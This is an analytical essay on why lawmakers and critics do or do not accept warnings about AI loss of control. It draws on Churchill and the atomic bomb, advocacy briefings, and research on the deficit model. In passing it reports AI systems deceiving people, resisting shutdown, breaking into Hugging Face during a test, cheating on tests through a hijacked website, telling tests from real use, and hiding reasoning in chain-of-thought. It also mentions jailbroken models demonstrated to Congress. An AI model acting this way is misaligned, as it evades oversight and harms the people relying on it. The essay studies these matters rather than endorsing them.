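That memorandum is good evidence for the rival explanation. In the text reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), the two leaders reject the suggestion that the world be told about the bomb so that countries could agree on its control and use. They insist on "the utmost secrecy" and order enquiries into Bohr's activities to make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians. They seem to have understood the proposal well enough to find it dangerous, and it is not obvious that telling a rival about a secret weapon during a war would have been wise.

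The historians Barton Bernstein and Martin Sherwin believe that Churchill saw the bomb's importance early and wanted it to deter or threaten the Soviet Union after the war. His draft note of March 1945 shows that he had at least part of the concept of an arms race. In it, he opposed telling France or Russia anything because "even six months will make a difference should it come to a show-down".

Hymans disagrees, arguing that Churchill had only a "dim understanding" of the bomb until 22 July 1945, when he received the full report of the first test. Hymans attributes the passion of the March draft to Churchill's loathing of the French leader Charles de Gaulle, and notes that the final version left out the main claims about the bomb's value. Churchill also acted oddly for someone who thought he was about to acquire a decisive weapon. He then took nearly three weeks to answer a question about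 how Britain should consent to the bombing of Japan, and nearly four more to return the draft orders. He was furious when President Truman delayed the Potsdam conference until after the test, apparently without seeing why Truman wanted to wait.

Within days of hearing the details of the bomb, Churchill no longer minded telling the Russians about it. According to an account in the official American record of the Potsdam conference, published by the Office of the Historian, he said after the full report that he now understood why Truman had suddenly started bossing the Russians about, and that he felt the same way. He was inclined to use the bomb as an argument in the negotiations.

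Churchill's view changed within a few days mainly because he learned a fact, the size of the explosion, so the change is not strong evidence that he had lacked the ideas to understand the bomb. Nor did learning this fact persuade him of Bohr's view. According to a diary that Hymans quotes, he talked at Potsdam about being able to threaten to blot out Moscow and other Soviet cities. He now saw the bomb as a winning weapon rather than just a bigger bomb, but he still didn't take into account that the Soviets would one day have one too.

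In a 1924 article quoted in Churchill Archive's *Churchill and Nuclear Weapons*, Churchill imagined a bomb the size of an orange that could destroy a township. In an essay of the early 1930s, he doubted whether democratic politicians could handle such weapons. Graham Farmelo argues in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Churchill and the Bomb* that no other leader was better prepared for them. Yet the historian Paul Addison, reviewing Farmelo's book on the subject, repeats Farmelo's observation that the making of the real bomb failed to capture Churchill's imagination. Churchill may have had the right idea as an essayist but failed to use it as prime minister, much as the students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology knew about bathtubs but didn't apply the idea to carbon dioxide.

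He changed his position again in 1954, after reading about a speech on the hydrogen bomb's destructive power, and spent his last months in office urging the Soviet and American leaders to meet. The Soviet Union had nuclear weapons by then, which gave him a new reason to negotiate besides his clearer understanding of the danger.

The most likely explanation for 1944 combines the two readings. Churchill underestimated the bomb, which made the problem Bohr raised seem small, and he had other reasons not to examine it more closely. Hymans thinks the main reason was Churchill's hope that an exclusive atomic partnership would help unite Britain with the United States. Anderson and Cherwell both favoured working on international control. Anderson had studied the chemistry of uranium, which may have helped him see the danger, but he was also less committed to Churchill's plans for the alliance.

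### What British parliamentarians said about AI

Churchill had been reading and writing about atomic bombs for 20 years, but most of the British parliamentarians who met Leticia García Martínez of ControlAI knew AI mainly as a chatbot. Her first report covers more than 70 briefings up to May 2025. Her second, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2026), covers 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, including those in the first report, so the two are not independent. Of these, 126 were with parliamentarians and 14 only with their staff. MPs made up 42% of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%.

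García Martínez estimated in 2025 that 80–85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasionally using ChatGPT for tasks such as drafting a speech. She didn't test them, so the figure is an impression, but it is believable. Many asked basic questions and seemed relieved to have someone to ask.

The best evidence in either report of a missing concept is that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that no engineer programs an AI system to deceive people or resist shutdown. Disagreement or distrust can't easily explain that surprise. Someone who already knew that training produces behaviour nobody wrote might have called the examples unconvincing, but would have had no reason to be surprised that nobody had programmed the behaviour. Some of the surprise may have had a simpler cause, such as learning that AI systems had deceived anyone at all.

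Other remarks are harder to interpret. One parliamentarian, after hearing about the risks, said that a company's board would stop it from developing an AI system that posed unacceptable risks, because "That is what boards are for!" The parliamentarian may have pictured a danger that shows up early in the product, like a faulty brake, so that somebody can report it to the board. In that case the missing idea is that developers can't read a system to find out what it will do. Or the remark may have had nothing to do with AI and expressed faith in how companies are run. García Martínez responds by asking whether boards always work perfectly, which addresses only the second possibility.

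A parliamentary staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" The staffer may have had no concept of an agent, or may have understood the warning and thought the technology too weak for it to matter. It is sensible to judge a machine by what one has seen it do, and in early 2025 a staffer had probably seen ChatGPT do little more than this. Describing the break-in at Hugging Face would be a better reply than defining an agent. García Martínez jokes that a robot doing a backflip gives people a stronger gut feeling for what is coming than any polished pitch. That may be true, but it also leads them to worry about the robot's body.

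When people think a system must be conscious or evil to scheme, she briefly explains that a system can correctly infer that the strategy its developer intended is not the best one for its own long-term goals. This is accurate, but the listener has to know what "goals" means for a machine. Someone who thinks only conscious beings have goals will take the explanation as confirmation that a scheming system must be conscious. She would do better to begin with an example of something that pursues a goal without being conscious, such as a chess program.

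García Martínez quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's advice that speakers need to go back more than one step, so she went into these meetings looking for gaps in knowledge. She also relied on brief notes, and odd remarks are easier to remember than sensible ones. She doesn't say how many people held each misconception, so her reports show that some legislators have these beliefs, but not how common they are.

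One of her observations does fit the missing-concept explanation well. She had expected legislators' political party to make a big difference to the meetings, but found that other things mattered more, such as a background in computer science or an interest in problems like the environment, which require many groups to cooperate. If she is right, legislators' existing knowledge affected the conversation more than their party did.

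### "Grown, not built"

García Martínez explains how AI differs from other software mainly by saying that it is "grown, not built". She cites a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that developers understand perhaps 3% of how their AI systems work.

The three-word phrase conveys two of the five ideas behind the switch-off warning: that training produces the behaviour, and that the developers can't read the finished system. It also changes what kind of thing the listener thinks the system is before adding facts, as research on conceptual change recommends. Being easy to repeat is useful too. García Martínez points out that parliamentarians who support a campaign will have to explain why to constituents and colleagues, so they need an argument they can remember.

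Saying that a system is "grown" can mislead listeners. Farmers grow tomatoes without understanding the chemistry inside the plant, so a listener might conclude that we can manage the system without understanding it. Growing also sounds natural, as if nobody were responsible for the result, but companies choose the data, the training method and when to release the system. Some people may take "grown" to mean that the system is alive.

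The phrase "grown, not built" doesn't explain why a system would resist being switched off, since plants are grown too and don't resist being pulled up. To understand why a system might, the listener also needs the ideas that something can have a goal without having feelings and that staying on helps with most goals. García Martínez adds that companies are developing agents as well as tools. This explains that a system could act, but the listener still needs a reason why it would resist.

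ControlAI has published no test of whether people who hear the phrase "grown, not built" can reason with it. A parliamentarian could repeat it in a debate without knowing what it implies, as easily as people now say "hallucination". Asking parliamentarians what an AI company could do if its system began deceiving users would show which of them still thought of AI as ordinary software.

### Famous names before the explanation

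ControlAI's briefings begin with who is worried about AI, rather than how it works. García Martínez found that when she opened by saying that AI could cause human extinction, listeners would ask "How so?", and she felt she lacked the authority to answer convincingly. She now starts with the 2023 statement that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. She hands over the list of signatories, explains who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are, and points out the heads of the big AI companies. Sometimes the parliamentarian notices Bill Gates's name. She then explains what worries the signatories.

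American campaigners use the same order. The four-page handout for congressional offices in Alon Torres's *Congressional Briefing Printouts* starts with "who is sounding the alarm". His one-page *Meeting Cheat Sheet* gives numbers of signatories to mention and a reply for anyone who says the warning "Sounds like science fiction". Szilard had the same idea in 1939 when he asked Einstein to sign a letter that Szilard could have sent himself.

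Legislators can't check most technical claims, so it is reasonable for them to rely on experts, and a famous expert may be more likely to get the ten minutes that an explanation needs. But authority in one subject doesn't always carry over to another. Anderson and his colleagues hoped that Bohr's prestige would impress Churchill, but Churchill resented being lectured on international affairs by a physicist. A minister may likewise trust Hinton about neural networks but not about regulation. When parliamentarians suggest that company heads are exaggerating to attract investment, García Martínez points to independent scientists and to employees who risked losing large sums by speaking out, which addresses the doubt about motives but doesn't explain how the technology could cause harm.

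The order also makes the results hard to interpret. If a parliamentarian supports the campaign at the end of a 45-minute meeting, the explanation may have persuaded them, or the list of names may have done so in the first five minutes. ControlAI could have found out by tossing a coin before each meeting to decide whether the names or the explanation came first, and then asking every listener why a system might resist shutdown. Suppose it had held 70 meetings of each kind, and about 40% of listeners usually signed. The smallest difference in sign-ups that it would have had an 80% chance of detecting is about

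$$2.8 \times \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.4 \times 0.6}{70}} \approx 0.23$$

or 23 percentage points. That is a large difference, so sign-ups alone might have settled nothing, but the answers to the question would have been informative in their own right.

### What a signature shows

In the first report, one in three of the lawmakers who met ControlAI publicly backed its campaign. Staffers and MPs had wrongly predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez treats a public stance as a "tangible, verifiable signal" that a legislator understands the issue and cares about it. As she says, it is better evidence of support than a kind word at the end of a meeting, because parliamentarians are too polite to tell a visitor that she has wasted their time. Bohr's impression of Roosevelt shows that such politeness can mislead.

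Signing isn't evidence of understanding, though. The campaign's statement correctly reports that leading scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It praises specialised AI but says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and it asks Britain to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. A parliamentarian who thinks of superintelligence as a weapon that China might build, or who simply wants technology companies to follow rules, could sign all of it without understanding any of the five ideas behind the switch-off warning.

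Some signatories had not even heard the explanation. In an assessment of the campaign, lgonza (2026) and a co-author report 125 signatories by 5 May 2026 and just over 160 meetings. About 48.5% of the politicians who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting. If every meeting had been with a new person, this would give about

$$0.485 \times 160 \approx 78$$

signatories, which leaves roughly 47 who signed by email or before their meeting had started. They may have read about the subject elsewhere, but ControlAI's briefing can't have been what taught them.

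The share who signed also seems to have risen from one in three to nearly one in two. If the two figures count the same things, about 60% of those in the later meetings must have signed. ControlAI may have become better at explaining, but García Martínez says support became easier to win once 40 or 50 parliamentarians had signed, because members saw trusted colleagues on the list and introduced one another. She also mentions growing alarm about deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development. Any of the factors she describes could have raised the rate without anyone understanding loss of control better.

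The assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concludes that it is among the fastest and cheapest at recruiting politicians. ControlAI gained 125 signatories in 16 months, or about 94 a year, while Zero Hour, a small group that promotes a climate and nature bill, gained about 45 a year. However, the assessment is only loosely independent. Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, which ControlAI staff helped to found and which works with ControlAI, and ControlAI commented on the draft. The authors disclose all this and ask for criticism. They also count only sign-ups, although campaigns ask for very different things, from a name on a list to support for a particular law.

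If the comparison is roughly right, it counts against a simple version of the missing-concept theory. ControlAI recruited faster even though its subject was far less familiar than climate change, and missing concepts should have slowed it down. The obvious explanation is that politicians can support a warning without having the concepts behind it. If so, missing concepts affect what politicians do after giving their support more than whether they give it.

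Supporters' later actions give a little more evidence of what they understand. In March 2026, a group of MPs from several parties proposed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. That power would make little sense to someone who expected the company to patch a dangerous system in time. But ControlAI helped to draft the amendment, so it may not reflect the MPs' own understanding. Supporters' own speeches would be better evidence, particularly their unscripted answers when another member objects. A researcher could start with the two debates on superintelligence that the House of Lords has held.

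### Reports from Congress

*Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Akash and hath, discusses the 50 to 70 meetings Akash had with congressional staff in May and June 2023, while working on projects for the Center for AI Safety. He had expected staffers to laugh at talk of extinction, but most had no firm opinion, and many were grateful for the chance to ask what a large language model was or how many companies made the most advanced ones. They also asked about deepfakes and about how to regulate AI without losing to China.

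Akash recalls that some staff were already "quite worried about SkyNet-like AIs". SkyNet is the computer network that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. He counted this as a good reception, and politically it was, but the remark doesn't show whether they had a film in mind or were using the name as shorthand. Akash rarely stressed loss of control, which he included in a longer list of dangers, so his meetings provide little evidence of how well staff would have understood it. He later thought he should have emphasised it more.

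His clearest finding is that many staffers seemed sincerely concerned about extinction but had no plans to do anything about it. They were glad that somebody else was working on the problem. Only about a tenth of the offices were thinking of introducing a bill or playing a central part in one. Staff had perhaps a hundred other priorities, and several wanted to see draft legislation, which he didn't have. A British parliamentarian made a similar complaint to García Martínez halfway through a briefing: "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." These listeners lacked time or a remedy, and explaining instrumental convergence again would not have provided either.

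García Martínez also quotes an American advocate who was shocked by what congressional offices didn't know. At least five were surprised that existing whistleblower laws don't cover AI developers, a missing fact that one sentence can supply. One member of Congress didn't know that people can't readily interpret the workings of a large language model. This is closer to a missing concept, because understanding it changes what someone expects a company to be able to fix. A director of a district office asked for material to help explain what a data centre is. The advocate attributes all three gaps to too few people visiting Washington, but the gap about language models would take much longer to fix than the one about whistleblower laws.

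By April 2026, members of Congress had plenty to say about AI. The Office of Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a roundtable held by a House Oversight subcommittee. James Walkinshaw worried that federal workers were putting sensitive data into chatbots. William Timmons asked about a ban on using a person's likeness in AI-generated pornography. Yassamin Ansari raised the use of AI in the war with Iran and AI's energy consumption. Eric Burlison said that AI in one company's factories was the closest thing to *Star Trek* he had seen.

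Leaked data and fake pornography are real harms, and asking about them is part of a committee's job. A member with a few minutes to speak may pick a problem that constituents have complained about and that a law could address. The members' focus on familiar subjects therefore does not necessarily mean that they lacked the concepts for anything else.

Two of the remarks came closer to loss of control. John McGuire feared that an AI system might stop American forces from taking lethal action because it had reached a "moral" conclusion. He may have imagined a machine with a conscience, but a system that overrides the people in charge of it is what the warning describes, even if most people would find this example less frightening than he did. Eli Crane asked the panel whether, in the AI race, "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". He could have meant weapons or machines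 that nobody controls, and the article doesn't report that anyone asked him which.

Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* describes another briefing that month, which made a stronger impression. Members of the House Homeland Security Committee saw AI models with their safety restrictions bypassed, and ways to use them for a school shooting or a bombing. August Pfluger called it "very scary" and wanted guardrails to keep children safe. Andy Ogles said such easy access made it more likely that "the wrong person gets it".

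Like Roosevelt, these members heard about a dangerous person with a new weapon, and they reacted at once. The demonstration was also vivid and took place in front of them, which may explain as much of their reaction as the familiar subject does. Testing this would require showing a similar committee an equally vivid case of a model doing harm that nobody had asked for. Campaigners can encourage legislators to think of AI in familiar terms. PauseAI's *US Lobby Guide* advises volunteers to connect AI with each legislator's existing priorities and committee work, whereas García Martínez insists on giving everyone the same message. Tailoring probably gets more attention, but a member of a homeland security committee who hears about AI as a tool for terrorists may keep thinking of it that way.

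## Studies that separate not understanding from disagreeing

A legislator who dismisses a warning about AI may have misunderstood it, or may have understood it and disagreed. The person giving the warning has a reason to prefer the first explanation, because the solution is then to explain more. Attributing disagreement to a lack of information is known as the deficit model.

Social scientists first criticised the deficit model in disputes over technologies that experts liked. Supporters of nuclear power, and later of genetically modified food, often thought people feared these technologies out of ignorance. People who warn about AI think instead that ignorance makes the public too calm. An AI company could just as easily say that ignorance makes the public too frightened, and cite the German survey in which AI experts saw less risk than everybody else.

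### Sheep farmers and the wrong soil

The best-known criticism of the deficit model is based on events in Cumbria, in northern England, where thunderstorms in May 1986 brought down radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident. In *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, the sociologist Brian Wynne (1992) reports that officials first said there would be no effects, but on 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas. Scientists confidently expected the ban to last three weeks, but in July the government extended it indefinitely. The last restrictions ended on 1 June 2012, 26 years after they began, according to Nisbet (2026) in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*.

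The three-week forecast came from a reasonable calculation. Nisbet reports that lamb samples contained 1,500 becquerels of radioactive caesium per kilogram, compared with a limit of 1,000, and that lambs get rid of about half their caesium every 12 days. If they took in no more, the level after $t$ days would be

$$C(t) = 1500 \times 2^{-t/12}$$

That falls below the limit within a week and reaches about 450 after three. But the scientists' calculation left out the caesium the lambs were still taking in. They had relied on studies of lowland clay soils, which hold caesium so that plants can't absorb it. The hills have acid, peaty soil, so the grass kept absorbing caesium and the sheep kept eating it.

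Farmers who followed the advice to hold on to their lambs ran short of grass and could lose their compensation. The scientists also ignored what the farmers knew. In one experiment, they spread a mineral called bentonite on the hillside to see if it would bind the caesium, and fenced sheep into the test plots. The farmers warned that these sheep were used to roaming open hills and would lose condition if confined. Wynne writes that the scientists later quietly abandoned the experiment for that reason.

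Some farmers suspected that the caesium came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear site. A reactor there had caught fire in 1957 and spread caesium over much the same hills, and the authorities had been secretive about it. Nisbet adds that nobody had measured radioactivity in the uplands before Chernobyl, so officials had no earlier figures to show the farmers.

Wynne interviewed farmers in depth and concluded that people judge information about a risk partly by how the institution behind it has treated them. A clearer leaflet would not have helped in this case, because the advice assumed the wrong type of soil. Times Higher Education's *Woolly thinking in the field*, a sceptical review of a book that includes Wynne's study, gives the more traditional interpretation that local people had great difficulty understanding science and distrusted experts. That may fit other cases in the book, but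 the reviewer concedes that the official advice in Cumbria rested on a false model. A fairer criticism is that Wynne interviewed farmers after the government had made its mistakes, so he can't show how many would have trusted it if it had made none.

The farmers did come to trust some scientists, though they never stopped distrusting central government. According to Nisbet, researchers from a local institute became more credible because they stayed on farms for days at a time and talked openly about what they didn't know. Farmers also helped to measure their own sheep and discussed the results. A speaker may therefore be mistaken to hide specialists' disagreements about AI to sound authoritative.

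Nobody has dealt with a superintelligence, so few people have practical knowledge of it comparable to the farmers'. But people may know a lot about the institutions that would have to control it. The parliamentarian who told García Martínez that a company's board would stop a dangerous project may well have known more about boards than she did.

### Facts, quizzes and values

Wynne studied one community, whereas Nick Allum and colleagues (2008), in *Science Knowledge and Attitudes across Cultures*, combined 193 national surveys from 40 countries to test whether people who know more science view it more favorably. They do, but only slightly. After allowing for other differences between people, the correlation was about 0.08, so knowledge accounted for less than 1% of the variation in attitudes.

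Short quizzes measure knowledge imperfectly, which makes a correlation look weaker than it is. Suppose the quiz and the attitude questions each had a reliability of 0.6, where 1 would mean no random error. The corrected correlation would still be only

$$\frac{0.08}{\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.6}} \approx 0.13$$

This is strong evidence against the deficit model as a general theory of why people like or dislike science. It is weaker evidence against the idea that lacking a specific concept can keep someone from understanding a specific warning. The quizzes asked about textbook facts, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms, and someone could answer every question correctly and still assume that programmers write an AI system's rules. Allum and colleagues also found that the relationship differed more between areas of science than between countries, so knowledge may matter more for some subjects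 than others. Field found a larger correlation, 0.23, between specialists' familiarity with instrumental convergence and their concern, but a handful of safety researchers may account for it.

Dan Kahan and colleagues (2009) tested how information affects people who know almost nothing about a technology. For *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology*, they surveyed more than 1,800 Americans, most of whom had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. Some were asked only whether its benefits would outweigh its risks, while others first read a short, balanced text about both. Among people who hadn't read the text, those with different values gave similar answers. Among people who had, those who valued individual freedom and respect for authority saw more benefit, while those who valued equality and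 collective action saw more risk.

Everyone in the second group had read the same text, so missing information can't explain why they ended up further apart. Kahan and colleagues also explained why earlier polls had found that people who knew about nanotechnology tended to like it. People whose values already favoured new technology were more likely to have read about it. With AI risk, people who are already suspicious of technology companies may likewise be more likely to read about loss of control.

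However, the text described possible benefits and harms without explaining in any depth how a tiny particle might injure someone, and the researchers measured opinions rather than understanding. Moscovici's theory of anchoring also predicts this split, because readers who lacked a concept for the technology would fit the new facts into whatever category their group already used. Ranney and Clark's text, which explained the mechanism of global warming, moved conservatives and liberals in the same direction. An experiment on AI could give some people a balanced list of risks and benefits and others an explanation of how training produces behaviour that nobody programmed, then compare the results.

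Information can change minds, at least if it answers the reasons someone actually has, so critics of the deficit model go too far when they imply that evidence hardly matters. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes research in which a chatbot discussed a conspiracy theory with someone who believed it and offered evidence that addressed that person's own reasons. Belief fell substantially and stayed lower, though many psychologists had thought such beliefs almost immune to correction. The effect also held when people thought the chatbot was human. A leaflet written for everyone can't address each reader's reasons in this way. The conversations also dealt with theories that the evidence contradicts, whereas nobody has comparable evidence about whether people will lose control of AI.

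### Eight weeks of argument about AI

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together on a study under agreed rules. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues used one in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) to find out why thoughtful people disagree so much about AI. They recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events, and the other two were specialists. The worried group was made up of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well.

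For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read background material and debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other side, where the two had to summarise each other's views. The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

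| | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| People | 11 | 11 |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median estimate before | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Raised their estimate | 5, plus one who corrected a typo | 0 |
| Lowered their estimate | 4 | 6 |

The gap between the medians shrank from 24.9 points to 19.9, almost entirely because the worried group became less worried. The debate doesn't explain most of that change. Three of the six who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

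The sceptics' small movement is partly a matter of arithmetic. A sceptic who doubled an estimate of 0.1% would have changed their mind a good deal, yet closed less than half a per cent of the gap. Nor could such a person consistently have expected much persuasion. If $q$ is the chance that they will later put the risk at 1% or more, then

$$q \times 1\% \leq 0.1\%$$

so $q$ can't be more than 10%. Otherwise their estimate should already have been higher.

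At the end, the researchers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side and grouped the answers under headings. The worried group's arguments for its own side fell under six headings, five of which also appeared in the sceptics' answers for that side. One of the five was instrumental convergence, which a sceptic listed as "possible, perhaps likely, under certain preconditions". Never having heard of the concept clearly wasn't why these sceptics dismissed the risk.

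The worried group did a little worse, as its version included only four of the sceptics' six headings. It left out the arguments that we have too little evidence that AI systems would want to harm large numbers of people, and that 2100 is too soon. Each person could give only three arguments, so they may have known these two but ranked them lower. But the second omission matters, because timing was one of the biggest differences between the groups.

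Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that within the next thousand years AI would cause some severe harm, such as extinction or the loss of half the population. The worried group's median estimate for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

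The sceptics also thought that the world usually changes slowly, that killing everybody is very hard, and that theoretical arguments with many steps are a poor guide to the future. The last point is a problem for the idea of inferential distance, because the sceptics had followed every step of a long argument and distrusted it partly for its length.

The groups looked for evidence that would reduce their disagreement. One of the most useful questions they found was whether, by 2030, METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Participants' answers implied that settling this question would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant only slightly, from 22.7 points to about 21.5. But the sceptics said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory would.

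Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that failure to engage with each other's arguments probably wasn't the main reason for the disagreement. This seems right for these 22 people. But the researchers judged the summaries themselves and never asked participants whether the other side had understood them, and some commented that it hadn't. The researchers also chose people because they disagreed strongly. The sceptics had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in an earlier forecasting tournament. They had debated the subject there, so the study excluded anyone those debates had persuaded. The study shows that informed disagreement exists, but not how common it is among legislators who know AI mainly as a chatbot.

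Adversarial collaborations on other subjects also seldom convert participants to the other side's view. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated.

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores forecasts on 38 questions from the earlier tournament, held in 2022 with 169 participants. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%.

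So expecting the world to change slowly made the superforecasters' AI forecasts less accurate. But they were about as accurate as the specialists across all 38 questions, and participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. Someone who made a wrong forecast about a mathematics competition could still be right that killing everybody is very hard.

### Premises that critics dispute

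Public critics of the warning show more precisely where informed people disagree. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly. They discuss the best-known illustration of instrumental convergence, in which a machine whose goal is to make paperclips seizes resources to make more. They understand why such a machine would seek power, but doubt that anyone would give it the chance to get it. They argue that owners would try a system on less important decisions before trusting it with important ones, and that a machine that took its orders absurdly literally would fail at that stage.

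The disputed premise is therefore about how people and companies behave, and there is evidence on both sides. Aircraft makers and hospitals test things before relying on them. But some AI models can distinguish a test from real use, and the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test. The break-in doesn't show, however, that an owner would give a badly behaved system control of a power grid.

Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes the psychologist's complaint that people who fear AI build "a chain of abstract reasoning" out of dubious assumptions and ignore findings from psychology, evolutionary biology and the history of technology. In 2026 Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in an open letter with four arguments, and Alexander replied with his own letter.

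Pinker first argues that intelligence isn't a single quantity that one can extrapolate from animals to people and on to superintelligence. He says any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word. He says research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that one general factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI models' test scores. He also mentions a 2017 joke paper that "proved" machines can never be larger than people, since everything is big in some ways and small in others, even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

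Alexander is more convincing than Pinker on whether abilities rise together, which is a good reason to expect the next model to be better at most things. But a general factor doesn't refute Pinker's point about experiments. Even a brilliant machine may still have to wait for patients to get better before it can tell whether a drug works. People disagree about how far a machine could get by reasoning alone, and a listener can reject Alexander's answer without lacking any concept.

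Even so, each man describes the other's view in a way the other would probably reject. Pinker writes that the people he criticises imagine superintelligence as "perfect omniscience", but Alexander says his argument requires only that AI become more intelligent than people. Alexander says Pinker seems to have thought at each stage that further progress was implausible. Yet in a 2023 remark that Alexander quotes, Pinker doubts only that AI will "improve exponentially", which is a much weaker claim.

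The critic in Persuasion who called the takeover scenario science fiction may have both a disagreement and a gap. The critic argues that self-improvement can't run away, because almost all real processes settle into an equilibrium. This is a disputed premise, and a sensible one, since a system that improves itself may run out of chips or easy improvements. (Its defenders would say that the process need not go on forever to leave people far behind.)

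The same critic also says AI has made computers more transparent than ever, because anyone can click on a chatbot's "thinking" indicator and read its deliberations. That looks more like a mistake about how the technology works. The "thinking" is more text that the model produces, and it can leave out what determined the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic put hints in test questions and found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Correcting this mistake might make the critic less confident that engineers would notice a problem, but it would not affect the argument about equilibrium. Asking whether a critic misunderstands or disagrees can therefore be too crude, because the answer may differ between premises.

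### Why Jacob Coxon's resignation got so much attention

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Prospect points out that the claim was not new. Nick Bostrom had published a book on the danger in 2014, and Geoffrey Hinton, a far more eminent scientist, had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about it. If the warning's content hadn't changed, something else must explain the response.

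Coxon was a persuasive messenger because he had no Anthropic shares to promote. He told Axios that he had left after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. The political scientist Majid Rafizadeh, in an opinion article for Arab News, gave such warnings weight because they came from industry insiders.

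Prospect objects to this deference and reasonably asks why so few people questioned how insiders arrived at their numbers. Someone who trains models has useful evidence about what those models can do, but no special knowledge of how quickly a government could respond to an emergency.

The timing also helped. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) notes that the weekend before, Reuters had revealed that a swarm of OpenAI agents had taken over a German website that anyone could edit and used it to cheat on tests. The Hugging Face break-in had happened two months earlier. Coxon called such events "warning shots".

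The incidents probably mattered more than the messenger. Hinton, also an insider, had resigned and given much the same warning before any of them happened. The Engagious focus groups also responded more strongly to the break-in than to famous names. Still, Coxon's resignation, the news about the website and Hubinger's reply all came within days of each other, so we can't separate their effects using this one case. A post that names a deadline for human extinction is also very easy to share.

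Missing concepts could still be part of the explanation if the incidents taught people something they needed to make sense of an old warning. But people may instead have understood the warning for years and been waiting for evidence, like the sceptical forecasters, which would produce the same surge of attention.

Press coverage suggests that the warning could spread without the concepts needed to understand it. Coxon had accused the companies of racing towards "self-improving superintelligence". LBC explained this as an AI agent's ability to recognise problems in its own code and "fix" itself, which makes it sound like software that repairs its own bugs. Rafizadeh gave a much better explanation, in which each version of a system is better at designing the next, so progress speeds up. He also said that such a system wouldn't have to be conscious or hate anyone. Both articles helped to spread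 the alarm, but only Rafizadeh's gave readers much chance of learning what it was about. View counts don't show what any of these people understood.

### When every disagreement looks like ignorance

The biggest danger of the missing-concepts explanation is that a speaker can use it to dismiss any critic's objection as uninformed. If a critic has never heard of instrumental convergence, the speaker can say she lacks the concept. If she knows the term, the speaker can say she has only learned the word. If she explains it correctly and still disagrees, the speaker can say that she hasn't really taken it in, and that people can't see their own gaps.

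Treating disagreement as confusion is insulting, and it keeps speakers from learning from their audience. The scientists in Cumbria could have avoided an experiment by listening to what the farmers said about fences. An AI researcher who hears only confusion in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument will miss a useful question about who would give a dangerous system its power, and why.

The explanation that a listener lacks a concept can be true even if people misuse it. Some people think that programmers write all of a chatbot's rules, and that belief changes how they interpret a warning. But someone who claims that a listener lacks a concept should name the concept in advance, predict the mistake its absence would cause, and drop the claim if the listener doesn't make that mistake.

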